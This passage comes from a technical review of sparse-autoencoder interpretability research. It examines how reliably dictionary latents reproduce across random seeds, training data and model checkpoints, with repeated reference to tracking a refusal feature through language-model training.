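Real dictionaries are too small and only approximate, so a second theorem, the recovery principle, is the more useful one. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms after the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every atom with

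$$p_i \geq C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on the size of the dictionary. The theorem requires that no atom occurs only in the company of another and that the dictionary has the right sparsity. It predicts partial agreement: two dictionaries should share the common atoms and may differ on the rare ones. Where Ghosh and colleagues' theorem promises complete agreement in the limit, this one tolerates imperfect training and undersized dictionaries.

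Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result for hierarchies, where one atom occurs only with another. The identity above leaves the directions undetermined, but each latent fires on the same inputs whatever the value of $\lambda$. A dictionary can therefore still recover when the general and the specific features are active. If refusal features form a hierarchy, this is a theoretical reason to match them by the inputs on which they fire.

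Peng and colleagues tested two text-embedding models, which produce one vector for each text, and got results consistent with the theory. They fitted dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of the directions for one model and 69.4 percent for the other had a match at 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries of equal size fitted to different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. For principal components, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the share was at most 15 percent.

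The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting as dictionaries grow will return in still larger ones. In one of the models, recovery of "begins with a" fell and then rose as dictionary size increased. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents per text as the largest, which suggests that an overly strict sparsity limit had caused the split.

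These results do not establish that atoms exist, and the constant $C$ is unknown, so researchers cannot use the theorem to predict which features a given dictionary will contain. A refusal feature is rare in web text, so it probably falls outside the guarantee. Fitting the dictionary to conversations that include many dangerous requests would raise the feature's $p_i$ and the chance that independent fits agree on it. But the theory concerns one fixed representation, and training changes the representation between checkpoints.

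## Fitting a dictionary twice to the same model

If a latent has a match at step 10,000 but none at step 1,000, either the model changed or the two fits happened to produce different latents. When two dictionaries are fit to the same checkpoint, a change in the model can't explain differences between them. The share of their latents that match is the same-checkpoint baseline. A match rate between checkpoints is evidence of change in the model only if it falls below this baseline.

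### Changing only the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) fitted two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents each to the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. This work introduced the strict rule that Ghosh and colleagues apply, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree at a cosine of 0.7. By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their latents. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 latents shared 30 percent. Both figures are the same in the 2025 preprint.

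Nearest-neighbour matching gives almost the same share as the Hungarian algorithm, so the choice of algorithm hardly affects the result. The threshold probably matters more. Pairs on which the two matchings agree have an average cosine of 0.72, so many of them must lie close to 0.7. Pairs on which they disagree average 0.33, and the latents in them are usually unrelated. In one seed, for instance, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other seed had a cosine of 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of longer words, often in foreign languages. The first latent was easy to interpret, but the second run had not learned it.

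Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries and found that about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents still had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 58 percent chance of failing to match in each dictionary, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3$ percent would have had no partner. The failures are therefore heavily concentrated in the same latents.

Dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger or had more active latents per token, and more when they were trained longer. Those trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported that over 90 percent of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement between dictionaries, since longer training tends to increase absorption but also increased the overlap.

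How often a latent fires also affects whether it has partners in other dictionaries. The most frequent latents had partners in all eight other dictionaries and the rarest had none, although some latents without partners fired quite often. A latent for refusal fires rarely, so it is less likely to have a partner.

### Latents that nearly always return

A single pair of dictionaries gives one match rate for all latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran enough repeats to give each latent its own. They fitted 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents each to the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, again changing only the seed. The reappearance rate of latent $i$ is the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a similar decoder direction:

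$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The average rate was about 75 percent, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent. It is higher probably in part because this rule does not use the encoder, though the model, location and dictionary size also differ.

Few latents are close to this average. About 52 percent are stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent are unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Stable latents fired on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. The two groups also respond to different things. When a language model described what each latent responds to, "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent and 32 percent. A latent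 for refused requests would fire rarely, like the unstable latents, but would respond to meaning, like many of the stable ones, so these averages do not show which group it would belong to.

Unstable latents also have less effect on the dictionary's reconstruction and the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a set of stable latents from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable latents slightly reduced explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary reproduces) and slightly worsened next-token predictions. Removing the stable latents did much more damage. However, the test averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters only for dangerous requests would look unimportant.

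Individual unstable latents seldom reappear in another run, but together they occupy nearly the same space each time. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents account for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for their own. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial 32-dimensional data, in which they confined 20 of 100 features to a single plane and left the other 80 unrestricted. Dictionaries recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run recovered the plane but divided it up differently.

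This suggests following a whole subspace through training when its latents cannot be matched. In GPT-2, though, that subspace is so large that knowing a direction lies in it reveals very little about what the direction represents. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the directions actually use, is 59 to 65 percent of the model's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500.

The GPT-2 results show that the type of dictionary greatly affects stability. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned firing threshold, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of $k$.

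| Dictionary type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU dictionary is by far the most reproducible but the worst at reconstruction. That may be acceptable for tracing lineages, as long as the feature of interest is not in the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

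A baseline from one setting doesn't apply to another. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, 6 percent of latents were unstable in dictionaries with 16,384 latents, compared with 47 percent in dictionaries four times as large. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22 percent at layer 4 to 3 percent at layer 10.

The baseline probably changes during training too. Gerasimov and colleagues fitted dictionaries to a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable latents collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. A study that compares step 0 with step 1,000 would therefore find few matches and record many births. Some of these would be real, but many of the step-0 latents would not have matched a second fit to step 0 either. The study therefore has to measure the baseline at every checkpoint it uses.

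### More data

Dictionaries may also differ because they were fitted to too few activations. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by fitting dictionaries to 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors, one per token, and comparing them with a reference dictionary fitted to 500 million. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B at layer 12. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary between tokens.

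| Activation vectors | BatchTopK: both matchings agree | BatchTopK: strictly shared | ReLU: both matchings agree | ReLU: strictly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Most latents had a recognisable counterpart early on, but their directions took much longer to line up. Reconstruction quality hardly changed over the same range. One ReLU dictionary with 16,384 latents scored 0.993 with 5 million vectors and 0.995 with 500 million on the standard measure of how well the model still predicts text from the reconstruction. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case, in which reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions between seeds was still within 1.5 percent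 of the value for random dictionaries. Low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that a second fit would produce the same latents.

Adding data does not remove the problem entirely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent with 10 billion tokens, even though the stable share was still rising slowly. One would expect a plateau if some features are not identifiable, which would violate an assumption of the convergence theorem.

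### Dictionaries that start from the same weights

The shares in the table are probably higher than they would be for dictionaries trained from different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries (2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). This would almost never happen among thousands of latents if the starting weights were different, so the two runs probably started from the same random weights.

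A shared seed also casts doubt on a well-known positive result. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov developed SAE Match, which pairs latents from neighbouring layers using only the dictionaries' weights. They reported good matches in Gemma 2 models using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the collection started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depend on this.

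Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so activations at neighbouring layers are similar. If two dictionaries start from identical weights and train on these similar activations, a given latent, such as latent 512, can change in much the same way in both, and the two runs can end in corresponding local minima. The matches between them are then probably due in part to the shared starting weights. Dictionaries trained from different seeds might describe the same two layers equally well but match far less often.

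The matches between layers are unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the common start. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents with a close counterpart in the next layer were mostly stable ones, which would probably have matched under different seeds too. The doubt is mainly about the matched latents that are not stable. Refitting one of each pair of Gemma dictionaries with a new seed would show how many matches depend on the common start.

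Checkpoint studies must also choose between a shared seed and different seeds. Using one seed for every checkpoint should reduce the number of false births and deaths, but it makes the baseline hard to measure. A second fit to the same checkpoint with the same seed and data would reproduce the first dictionary, giving a baseline of 100 percent. A baseline measured with different seeds would be too low for a chain built with a shared seed. The cleanest design uses different seeds throughout, so that the chain and the baseline contain the same amount of noise.

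### Six transitions in a model that never changes

Errors build up along a lineage. Suppose a researcher fits one dictionary to each of seven checkpoints, and 75 percent of latents find a match at each of the six transitions. Suppose also that the model did not change at all in this period, so every death is false. If failures are independent, the share of lineages that survive is

$$0.75^6 \approx 0.18.$$

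If the same quarter of latents fails to match every time, 75 percent survive. At Paulo and Belrose's match rate of 42 percent, 0.5 percent survive if failures are independent, and 42 percent survive if the same latents fail every time.

Real dictionaries fall between these extremes, and the reappearance rates from GPT-2 narrow the range. If every latent keeps its own rate $p$ and seeds are independent, its lineage survives six transitions with probability $p^6$. This probability is at least $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$ for stable latents, which make up 52 percent of the dictionary and so contribute between 38 and 52 percentage points to the surviving share. Unstable latents contribute almost nothing. The remaining latents must bring the average rate to 0.75, so they add between 3 and 17 points, depending on how their rates are spread. In total, between about 41 and 69 percent of lineages survive,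 so at least about 31 percent would end even if the model had stopped learning.

Chains can also continue when they should have ended. Suppose a latent fires on requests about weapons, its successor on requests about weapons and drugs in equal measure, and the next on requests about drugs alone. Each link has a co-activation of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ and passes a threshold of 0.7, yet the first and last latents never fire together. Comparing the two ends of the chain directly would catch this.

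A researcher can measure the survival rate without assuming independence by fitting seven dictionaries to one checkpoint, linking them with the same rule as the real chain, and counting the lineages that reach the end. Comparing this count with the count from the real checkpoints shows how much of the turnover might come from changes in the model.

A latent's reappearance rate determines how strongly its absence from a dictionary suggests that the model lacks the feature. If a refusal latent returns in 75 percent of fits to the final checkpoint, a single dictionary at step 1,000 would miss it a quarter of the time even if the model already had the feature. Five independent dictionaries would all miss it with a probability of $0.25^5$, or about 0.1 percent. For a latent with a rate of 5 percent, that probability is $0.95^5$, or 77 percent, so its absence from all five would be almost no evidence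 that the model lacked the feature. These calculations assume that the rate was the same at the earlier checkpoint, which the results for the random GPT-2 make doubtful. Still, fitting several dictionaries to each checkpoint is the most direct way to date a latent's first appearance with any confidence.

### Testing matches by their effects

Most of these match rates depend on angles between directions, but two latents with similar directions can still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many pass a test that compares their effects on the model's output. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11, possibly because later layers leave less computation in which small differences between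 two latents could grow.

In a related test, substitution, the researcher replaces a latent with its supposed counterpart and measures how much the model's predictions deteriorate. Cao and colleagues used this test for matches between layers and found their transport method competitive with the alternatives. For matches between seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark, under review at the journal TMLR, that compares cosine and optimal-transport matchers by both ablation and substitution. A refusal latent would need a more specific test of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests after the substitution.

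### Making dictionaries more reproducible

The easiest remedy is a penalty on the dictionary's weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. Among latents still in use after training, the strictly shared proportion rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But the penalty also disabled about 90 percent of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 latents in the setting with 40 active latents per token. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the proportion did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective size, but they did not compare the result with an ordinary dictionary of that size.

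Archetypal sparse autoencoders, which Fel and others introduced for image models, restrict the decoder directions themselves. Each direction must lie within the convex hull of the activations, so it must be a weighted average of real activation vectors. This limits how much the dictionaries from different runs can differ. Gerasimov and colleagues tried such dictionaries on text but could not get competitive reconstruction.

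Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute much of the inconsistency to the encoder, which has to estimate the strengths of all latents in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation vector, it searches for the strengths that best reconstruct the vector under an L1 penalty, then re-estimates them without the penalty to undo the shrinkage. Another term discourages latents that fire together from having similar directions. An experiment on artificial data with about 3,000 known features supports their explanation. When they kept a trained ReLU dictionary fixed and recomputed only the strengths, the correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98.

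Across GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two image models, matched decoder directions from different ConSDL runs had an average cosine of 0.84. This is 17.6 percent above the average of six other dictionary types, but only 1.9 percent above the best of them. ConSDL had a larger lead in the consistency of firing strengths, with an average correlation of 0.78, 13.3 percent above the best alternative. This second gain is more useful for comparing checkpoints, because firing patterns remain comparable when the model's coordinates drift. But the search adds computation to training, and Choi and colleagues tested only small models.

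Pooling doesn't change the training method but selects latents afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary, with far fewer unstable latents. Its latents were slightly easier to describe automatically (0.850 compared with 0.818), but scores on two tests of targeted ablation fell slightly. This selection could be a problem for a study of refusal, because it would probably exclude a latent that appears in only a fifth of the runs, however important that latent is. Pooling also requires several fits at every checkpoint.

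*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses splitting and absorption. An L1 penalty does not discourage splits, so *C2R* adds a penalty based on the square root of each latent's summed squared strengths. For a latent that fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, this is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If two latents with the same direction each take 50 of those tokens, the total is $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$, so splitting now increases the penalty. *C2R* weights the penalty by how similar the two latents' decoder directions are, so it has little effect on unrelated latents.

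Cross-sample Consistency Regularization (C2R) lowered the measured absorption rate from 19.1 to 6.6 percent in Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with 65,536 latents, with no loss in reconstruction. "Consistency" here means using the same latent for a feature across different texts. Jin and colleagues trained with five seeds to obtain confidence intervals, but did not match latents across seeds. Less absorption should make lineages easier to follow, but whether C2R raises the same-checkpoint baseline is still untested.

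## Matching separately fitted dictionaries across checkpoints

The most direct way to follow features through training is to fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint and then match the latents. Inglis tried this on Pythia-70M in *Sparse Features Through Time*, during a four-week course project in spring 2024. Inglis reported successful matches between checkpoints, with simple features appearing early and complex ones later, and presented the work as a step towards spotting potentially deceptive capabilities in larger models.

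Later studies of this kind have used models trained only to predict text, so they can't show how refusal develops, but they do test the method needed to show it. Xu and colleagues used warm starts, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applied crosscoders to training checkpoints. Both methods link the dictionaries during fitting. Separately fitted dictionaries have no such link, so comparing their features across checkpoints depends on matching them afterward.

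### Fifty lineages in Pythia

Stecher and colleagues carried out the most detailed study with separate fits. They took seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000) of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and fitted one TopK dictionary at each of four layers in every checkpoint, for 28 dictionaries per model. Each dictionary has 64 latents per residual stream dimension (49,152 in the smaller model and 65,536 in the larger), and 32 latents fire on each token.

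They matched consecutive checkpoints with the Hungarian algorithm, applying their 0.5 threshold to firing correlations over 20,000 token positions. They counted a lineage as persistent if it was present at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0.

This left 51 persistent lineages in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. Of these, 37 (73 percent) and 29 (59 percent) were already present at step 1,000, when the smaller model still predicted text poorly. Its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, was above 5 nats, meaning a typical probability below 1 percent. By the end of training, the loss had fallen to about 2.9 nats, a typical probability of about 5.5 percent. In the early layers, the persistent latents respond to patterns such as word endings and connectives. In deeper layers, they respond to legal boilerplate and to sentence openers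 such as "Although" and "Despite".

The definition accounts for part of this early start, because a lineage that lasts to the end and covers four of the six checkpoints must have begun by step 40,000. Of the 51 lineages that meet this rule, 37 date from step 1,000. Requiring five checkpoints leaves 43 lineages, and requiring all six leaves 37, but the stricter rules remove only lineages that began later. Stecher and colleagues report that these rules strengthen the result, since the share dating from step 1,000 rises to 86 percent and then 100 percent. However, any lineage present at all six checkpoints is present at step 1,000 by definition.

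The dates are also coarse because the study used none of Pythia's public checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000. A lineage "present by step 1,000" could have begun at step 30 or step 900. Between 35 and 40 percent of the smaller model's persistent latents were already weakly active at step 0, before any training.

Stecher and colleagues also found that latents appear, disappear and change about 40 times faster per step in the first 1 percent of training than afterwards. The first interval is 1,000 steps long and the second 9,000, so if refitting produced the same number of false births in both, their rate per step would fall ninefold without any change in the model. But the totals also fell. In Pythia-160M, births counted by the tokens on which newborn latents fire dropped from 1.29 million in the first interval to 154,000 in the second.

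*Learning to Read Out* provides independent evidence of a burst of early change. It fitted one shared dictionary to the matrix that produces Pythia's token scores, so it needed no matching. In three Pythia models, that matrix reorganised most between step 512 and about step 1,600. The early burst is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

### What the persistent latents do

To test whether the persistent latents matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once, across all four layers, and measured how much the loss rose from a baseline in which the model ran on its dictionaries' reconstructions. They compared the persistent latents with two control groups of about the same size. The first consists of non-persistent "roots", which are latents whose firing covers that of at least ten others. The second consists of "leaves", which cover no other latent. The table gives the rise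 in loss in nats, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 2.5, which is a large effect for 51 latents. Stecher and colleagues describe the gap between persistent latents and leaves in the smaller model as 91-fold, but the denominator of that ratio is indistinguishable from zero. Comparing persistent latents with non-persistent roots is more informative, because the two groups have a similar place in the hierarchy but different histories. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for these two groups overlap.

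In Pythia-410M, the persistent roots have a clearly larger effect than the non-persistent roots. But the leaves, which were meant to give a baseline near zero, also have a larger effect than the non-persistent roots. A latent's rank in the hierarchy therefore doesn't predict its effect in the same way in the two models, and the persistent latents have only about twice the effect of the leaves.

Stecher and colleagues asked a language model to label each of the smaller model's 51 latents from the eight tokens on which it fires most strongly. The language model labelled 32 with high or medium confidence. The other 19 respond mostly to pieces of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, HTML separators, and the replacement symbol that appears when a single byte of a longer character is printed alone. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55), while removing the other 32 raised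 it by 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17).

The fragment latents therefore account for the entire effect. Stecher and colleagues argue that the result holds without them because all 51 latents meet the criteria for persistence. Persistence does hold without the fragment latents, but the measured effect on predictions vanishes. The interval for the 19 is also very wide, perhaps because a few passages full of unusual characters dominate the average. Removing the persistent latents with a recognisable meaning made no measurable difference, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to follow refusal.

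Average loss on ordinary text is an insensitive test. A latent for legal boilerplate could matter a lot in contracts but barely affect the average. The study would need to remove each readable latent and measure the loss on the texts where it fires.

### Firing patterns before directions

The persistent latents' firing patterns settle early and their decoder directions settle late, which Stecher and colleagues call "function precedes direction."

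The first half of this finding results partly from how the latents were selected. The correlation threshold applies at every link, so a latent whose firing changed abruptly could never enter the persistent group. The matching places no such condition on directions. A fair comparison would also match latents by direction, despite the drift in coordinates, and measure how stable their firing patterns are.

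The second half is better supported. Refitting adds noise to every direction at every checkpoint, so this noise can't explain why the directions come steadily closer to their final values. The late drift that Xu and colleagues found with warm starts also supports it.

The late movement has a large effect on the model. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the persistent latents' decoder directions in the final model with those from step 1,000 and changed nothing else, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M. Both increases are slightly larger than those from removing the latents altogether. Some of the increase could come from the change of dictionary, since the two sets of directions come from separate fits. Taking the replacement directions from a second fit to the final checkpoint would show how much.

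For matching, this means that a threshold on decoder cosines would have cut nearly all of these lineages at the start.

### Would a second run find the same fifty?

Stecher and colleagues repeated the study from other starting weights, three more times for Pythia-160M and twice for Pythia-410M. The number of persistent latents varied by at most 12 percent, and at least 70 percent of them were again latents that started out broad. But the study compares only counts and doesn't match latents between runs, so two runs could each have 51 persistent latents with none in common. The existing data would allow such matching, because firing patterns on the 20,000 positions can be compared between runs as easily as between checkpoints.

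The result may be unreliable because the dictionaries had little training data. A batch size of 64 and 4,000 training steps give each dictionary 256,000 activation vectors, though an appendix gives 128,000 as the usual figure. Even the higher figure is only about five vectors per latent. With 5 million vectors, the BatchTopK dictionaries of Ghosh and colleagues still strictly shared only 2.2 percent of their latents with the reference. Many more latents had a recognisable counterpart, so matching by firing pattern may be less affected by limited training data than matching by direction.

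A rough calculation shows what is at stake. In Pythia-160M, 3,198 latents were alive at step 1,000, and 37 of them belong to persistent lineages that survived all five later transitions. If every latent had the same chance of finding a match each time, that chance would be

$$\left(\frac{37}{3198}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.41.$$

Paulo and Belrose found matches for 42 percent of latents between two dictionaries fitted separately to the same model. Their rule compares directions instead of firing patterns, and real latents are not all equally likely to be matched, so the two numbers are close partly by luck. Still, this much turnover can occur without any change in the model.

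Another of the study's figures is hard to reconcile with the count of 37. Stecher and colleagues divided the latents alive at step 1,000 into quarters by how broadly they fire, and report that 43 percent of the broadest quarter have lineages that reach the final checkpoint. A quarter of 3,198 is about 800, so about 340 lineages should count as persistent under the stated rule. A table caption mentions further criteria, including that a persistent latent must be a root, which may explain the difference. With 340 survivors, the match rate per transition would be at least 64 percent, which refitting alone could also produce. Nobody has measured the same-checkpoint baseline for these dictionaries, which would show whether refitting alone explains the rate.

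Only 0.6 percent of latents in the narrowest quarter have lineages that reach the last checkpoint. Training may preserve broad features and discard narrow ones, or dictionaries may recover broad latents more reliably. Gerasimov and colleagues saw a similar difference between broad and narrow latents across dictionaries trained with different seeds on a fixed GPT-2.

The same doubt applies to the study's attempt to predict persistence. Stecher and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six properties of each latent at step 1,000 to predict which latents would be persistent at the end. Its AUC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M, meaning that it scored a random persistent latent above a random other latent about four times in five. The most important property was how broadly a latent fires. The classifier may therefore have learned which latents a later dictionary will recover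 rather than which features the model will keep.

It is in any case a weak way to pick out individual persistent latents, because they are so rare. Of the 37 latents it ranked highest in Pythia-160M, four were persistent. That is 9.3 times better than chance, but a researcher who inspected the top 370 would still find fewer than half of the 37 persistent latents.

### A layer where every lineage ends

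Pythia-160M has no persistent lineages in layer 11, its last layer. The number of living latents there fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. Taken literally, this drop means that most of the layer's features disappeared, even though the model's loss on held-out text kept improving.

Stecher and colleagues traced it to a change in the shape of the activations. The effective rank of layer 11's activations dropped from 84 to 28 over the same interval and reached 13 by the end. The dictionary described these low-rank activations so poorly that replacing them with its reconstruction hurt predictions more than replacing them with their average. Refitting the dictionary on ten times as much data did not help much. It then had 38 living latents instead of 37, and its reconstruction was about as useful as the average.

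The model may have kept representing many of the same things in those 13 dimensions. A refusal latent in this layer would have appeared to die between steps 80,000 and 120,000, whether or not the model still represented refusal. Checking the reconstruction at every checkpoint would catch this kind of failure, and a probe for the feature could then show whether the activations still encoded it.

### Comparing whole populations

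If single latents are hard to follow, one can instead track how the mix of latents changes. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) did this in *How LLMs Learn*, using a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English and Japanese. They fitted a separate dictionary of 32,768 latents to each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. They classified a latent as English or Japanese if at least 90 percent of the texts that activate it most were in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

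At first, most latents were mixed, firing on random fragments of both English and Japanese. By the middle of training, many more were specific to one language. The mixed share then rose again, but these latents now responded to the same meaning in both languages. For example, one latent at the final checkpoint fires where a text defines a term, in either language.

Inaba and colleagues also read 100 latents per checkpoint by hand. Latents for a single token, such as "known", became common first, and latents for concepts later. The sample is small, so if 30 of 100 latents are of one kind, the true share could be from about 21 to 39 percent. They acknowledge that the labels also depend on the reader's judgement.

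The later version, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, drops the hand labels and extends the study to every layer of five models with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters. In place of the labels it uses a score,

$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{semantic}}}{H_{\text{token}}},$$

where $H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy, or diversity, of the tokens that activate a latent, and $H_{\text{semantic}}$ is the diversity left after grouping tokens with similar meanings. Take a latent that fires on "dog" half the time, on "cat" 40 percent of the time and on "hat" 10 percent. Grouping "dog" with "cat" lowers the entropy from 0.41 to 0.14, so $R$ is about 0.66. A latent that fires on many unrelated words scores near 0.

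In the middle layer of the largest model, latents were mixed and scored low until about 400 million training tokens. They then became specific to one language and scored higher until about 4 billion tokens. After that, the share of mixed latents grew again while scores stayed high, as one would expect if the model first learned each language separately and then connected them. The last stage was weaker in smaller models.

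This design avoids most of the matching problem because two dictionaries can differ in many latents and still contain the same proportion of Japanese ones. It assumes the proportions are stable across seeds, which repeated fits could check. But it can't show where a bilingual latent came from. The proportions would look the same whether an English latent for "assign" had broadened to include the Japanese word, two latents had merged, or a new one had formed beside them. For refusal, the method could show that latents for dangerous requests become more common after some step, but not whether the final refusal latent developed from one of them.

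Inaba and colleagues also took the part of the final model's activations that its bilingual latents describe and added a tenth of it to the activations of a checkpoint from step 10,000, about 2 percent of the way through training. Perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, fell from 22.43 to 21.96. With English latents it fell to 22.28, and with Japanese latents to 22.17. The gains are small, but activations from the final model would be unlikely to help an earlier one if the two used unrelated coordinates. Some directions at that checkpoint are therefore probably already comparable with those in the final model.

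### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, avoided matching by fitting a single dictionary to the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applying it to 25 checkpoints. The data were 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions, each represented by the activation vector at its last token. The dictionary has 512 latents, and exactly one fires per question. A language model named each latent from ten questions that activate it, and Sawmya and colleagues kept the names that passed a test on ten more. They assigned latents to school subjects by comparing the latents' names with subject titles.

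For the first 1,000 steps, fewer than 3 percent of these concepts were active. The share rose by 17.5 points between steps 10,000 and 20,000, fell by 31.8 points over the next 10,000 steps, then rose by 55.9 points by step 40,000. It was over 99 percent at the end. Concepts for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business were inactive until about step 10,000.

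These curves cannot show whether a concept was missing at an earlier checkpoint or represented along a different direction. If the model represented chemistry along a different direction at step 5,000, the final dictionary would not respond to it. The high share at the end is close to guaranteed because the dictionary was fitted to that checkpoint. Since one latent must fire on every question, a low share early on means that the questions all activated a few latents, or latents outside the named set, not that the activations were empty.

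The sudden dip fits the same explanation. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the representations may have been reorganised or that training was briefly less effective. A model is unlikely to lose a third of its school-subject concepts in 10,000 steps and then regain them, so a temporary shift in the activations seems more plausible.

Their paper contains a tool that could help. To compare models of different sizes, they rotated each model's activations to fit those of the 12-billion-parameter model as closely as possible:

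$$W^\ast = \arg\min_{W}\,\|X W - X_{\text{12B}}\|_F,$$

where $X$ holds a smaller model's activations on the questions, $X_{\text{12B}}$ holds the large model's, and $W$ must preserve lengths and angles. They did not do this for the checkpoints. If the early concepts appeared after such a rotation, drift would be the better explanation.

Rotation also has limits. In the comparison of model sizes, the share of concepts that were active rose from under 5 percent at 160 million parameters to about 95 percent at 410 million. One of the paper's two measures of alignment quality also rose sharply starting at 410 million, so some of the increase may come from a better fit between the coordinates.

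The latents' names also add some uncertainty. The closest latent to "History" is called "Social Dynamics and Influence", with a similarity of 0.39, and the next is "Comparative Analysis". A curve built from these latents may have little to do with history. A latent called "refusal" would need the same scrutiny, preferably by testing it on labelled requests instead of comparing names.

### Features that fire too rarely to count

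The Pythia study's cut-off for a living latent, firing on 0.5 percent of tokens, is strict. In the smaller model, 32 of 49,152 latents fire on each token, so the average latent fires on 0.065 percent of tokens, or 13 of the 20,000. The cut-off is almost eight times that rate. At the final checkpoint, 2,408 of the 196,608 latents in the four dictionaries passed it, about 1.2 percent.

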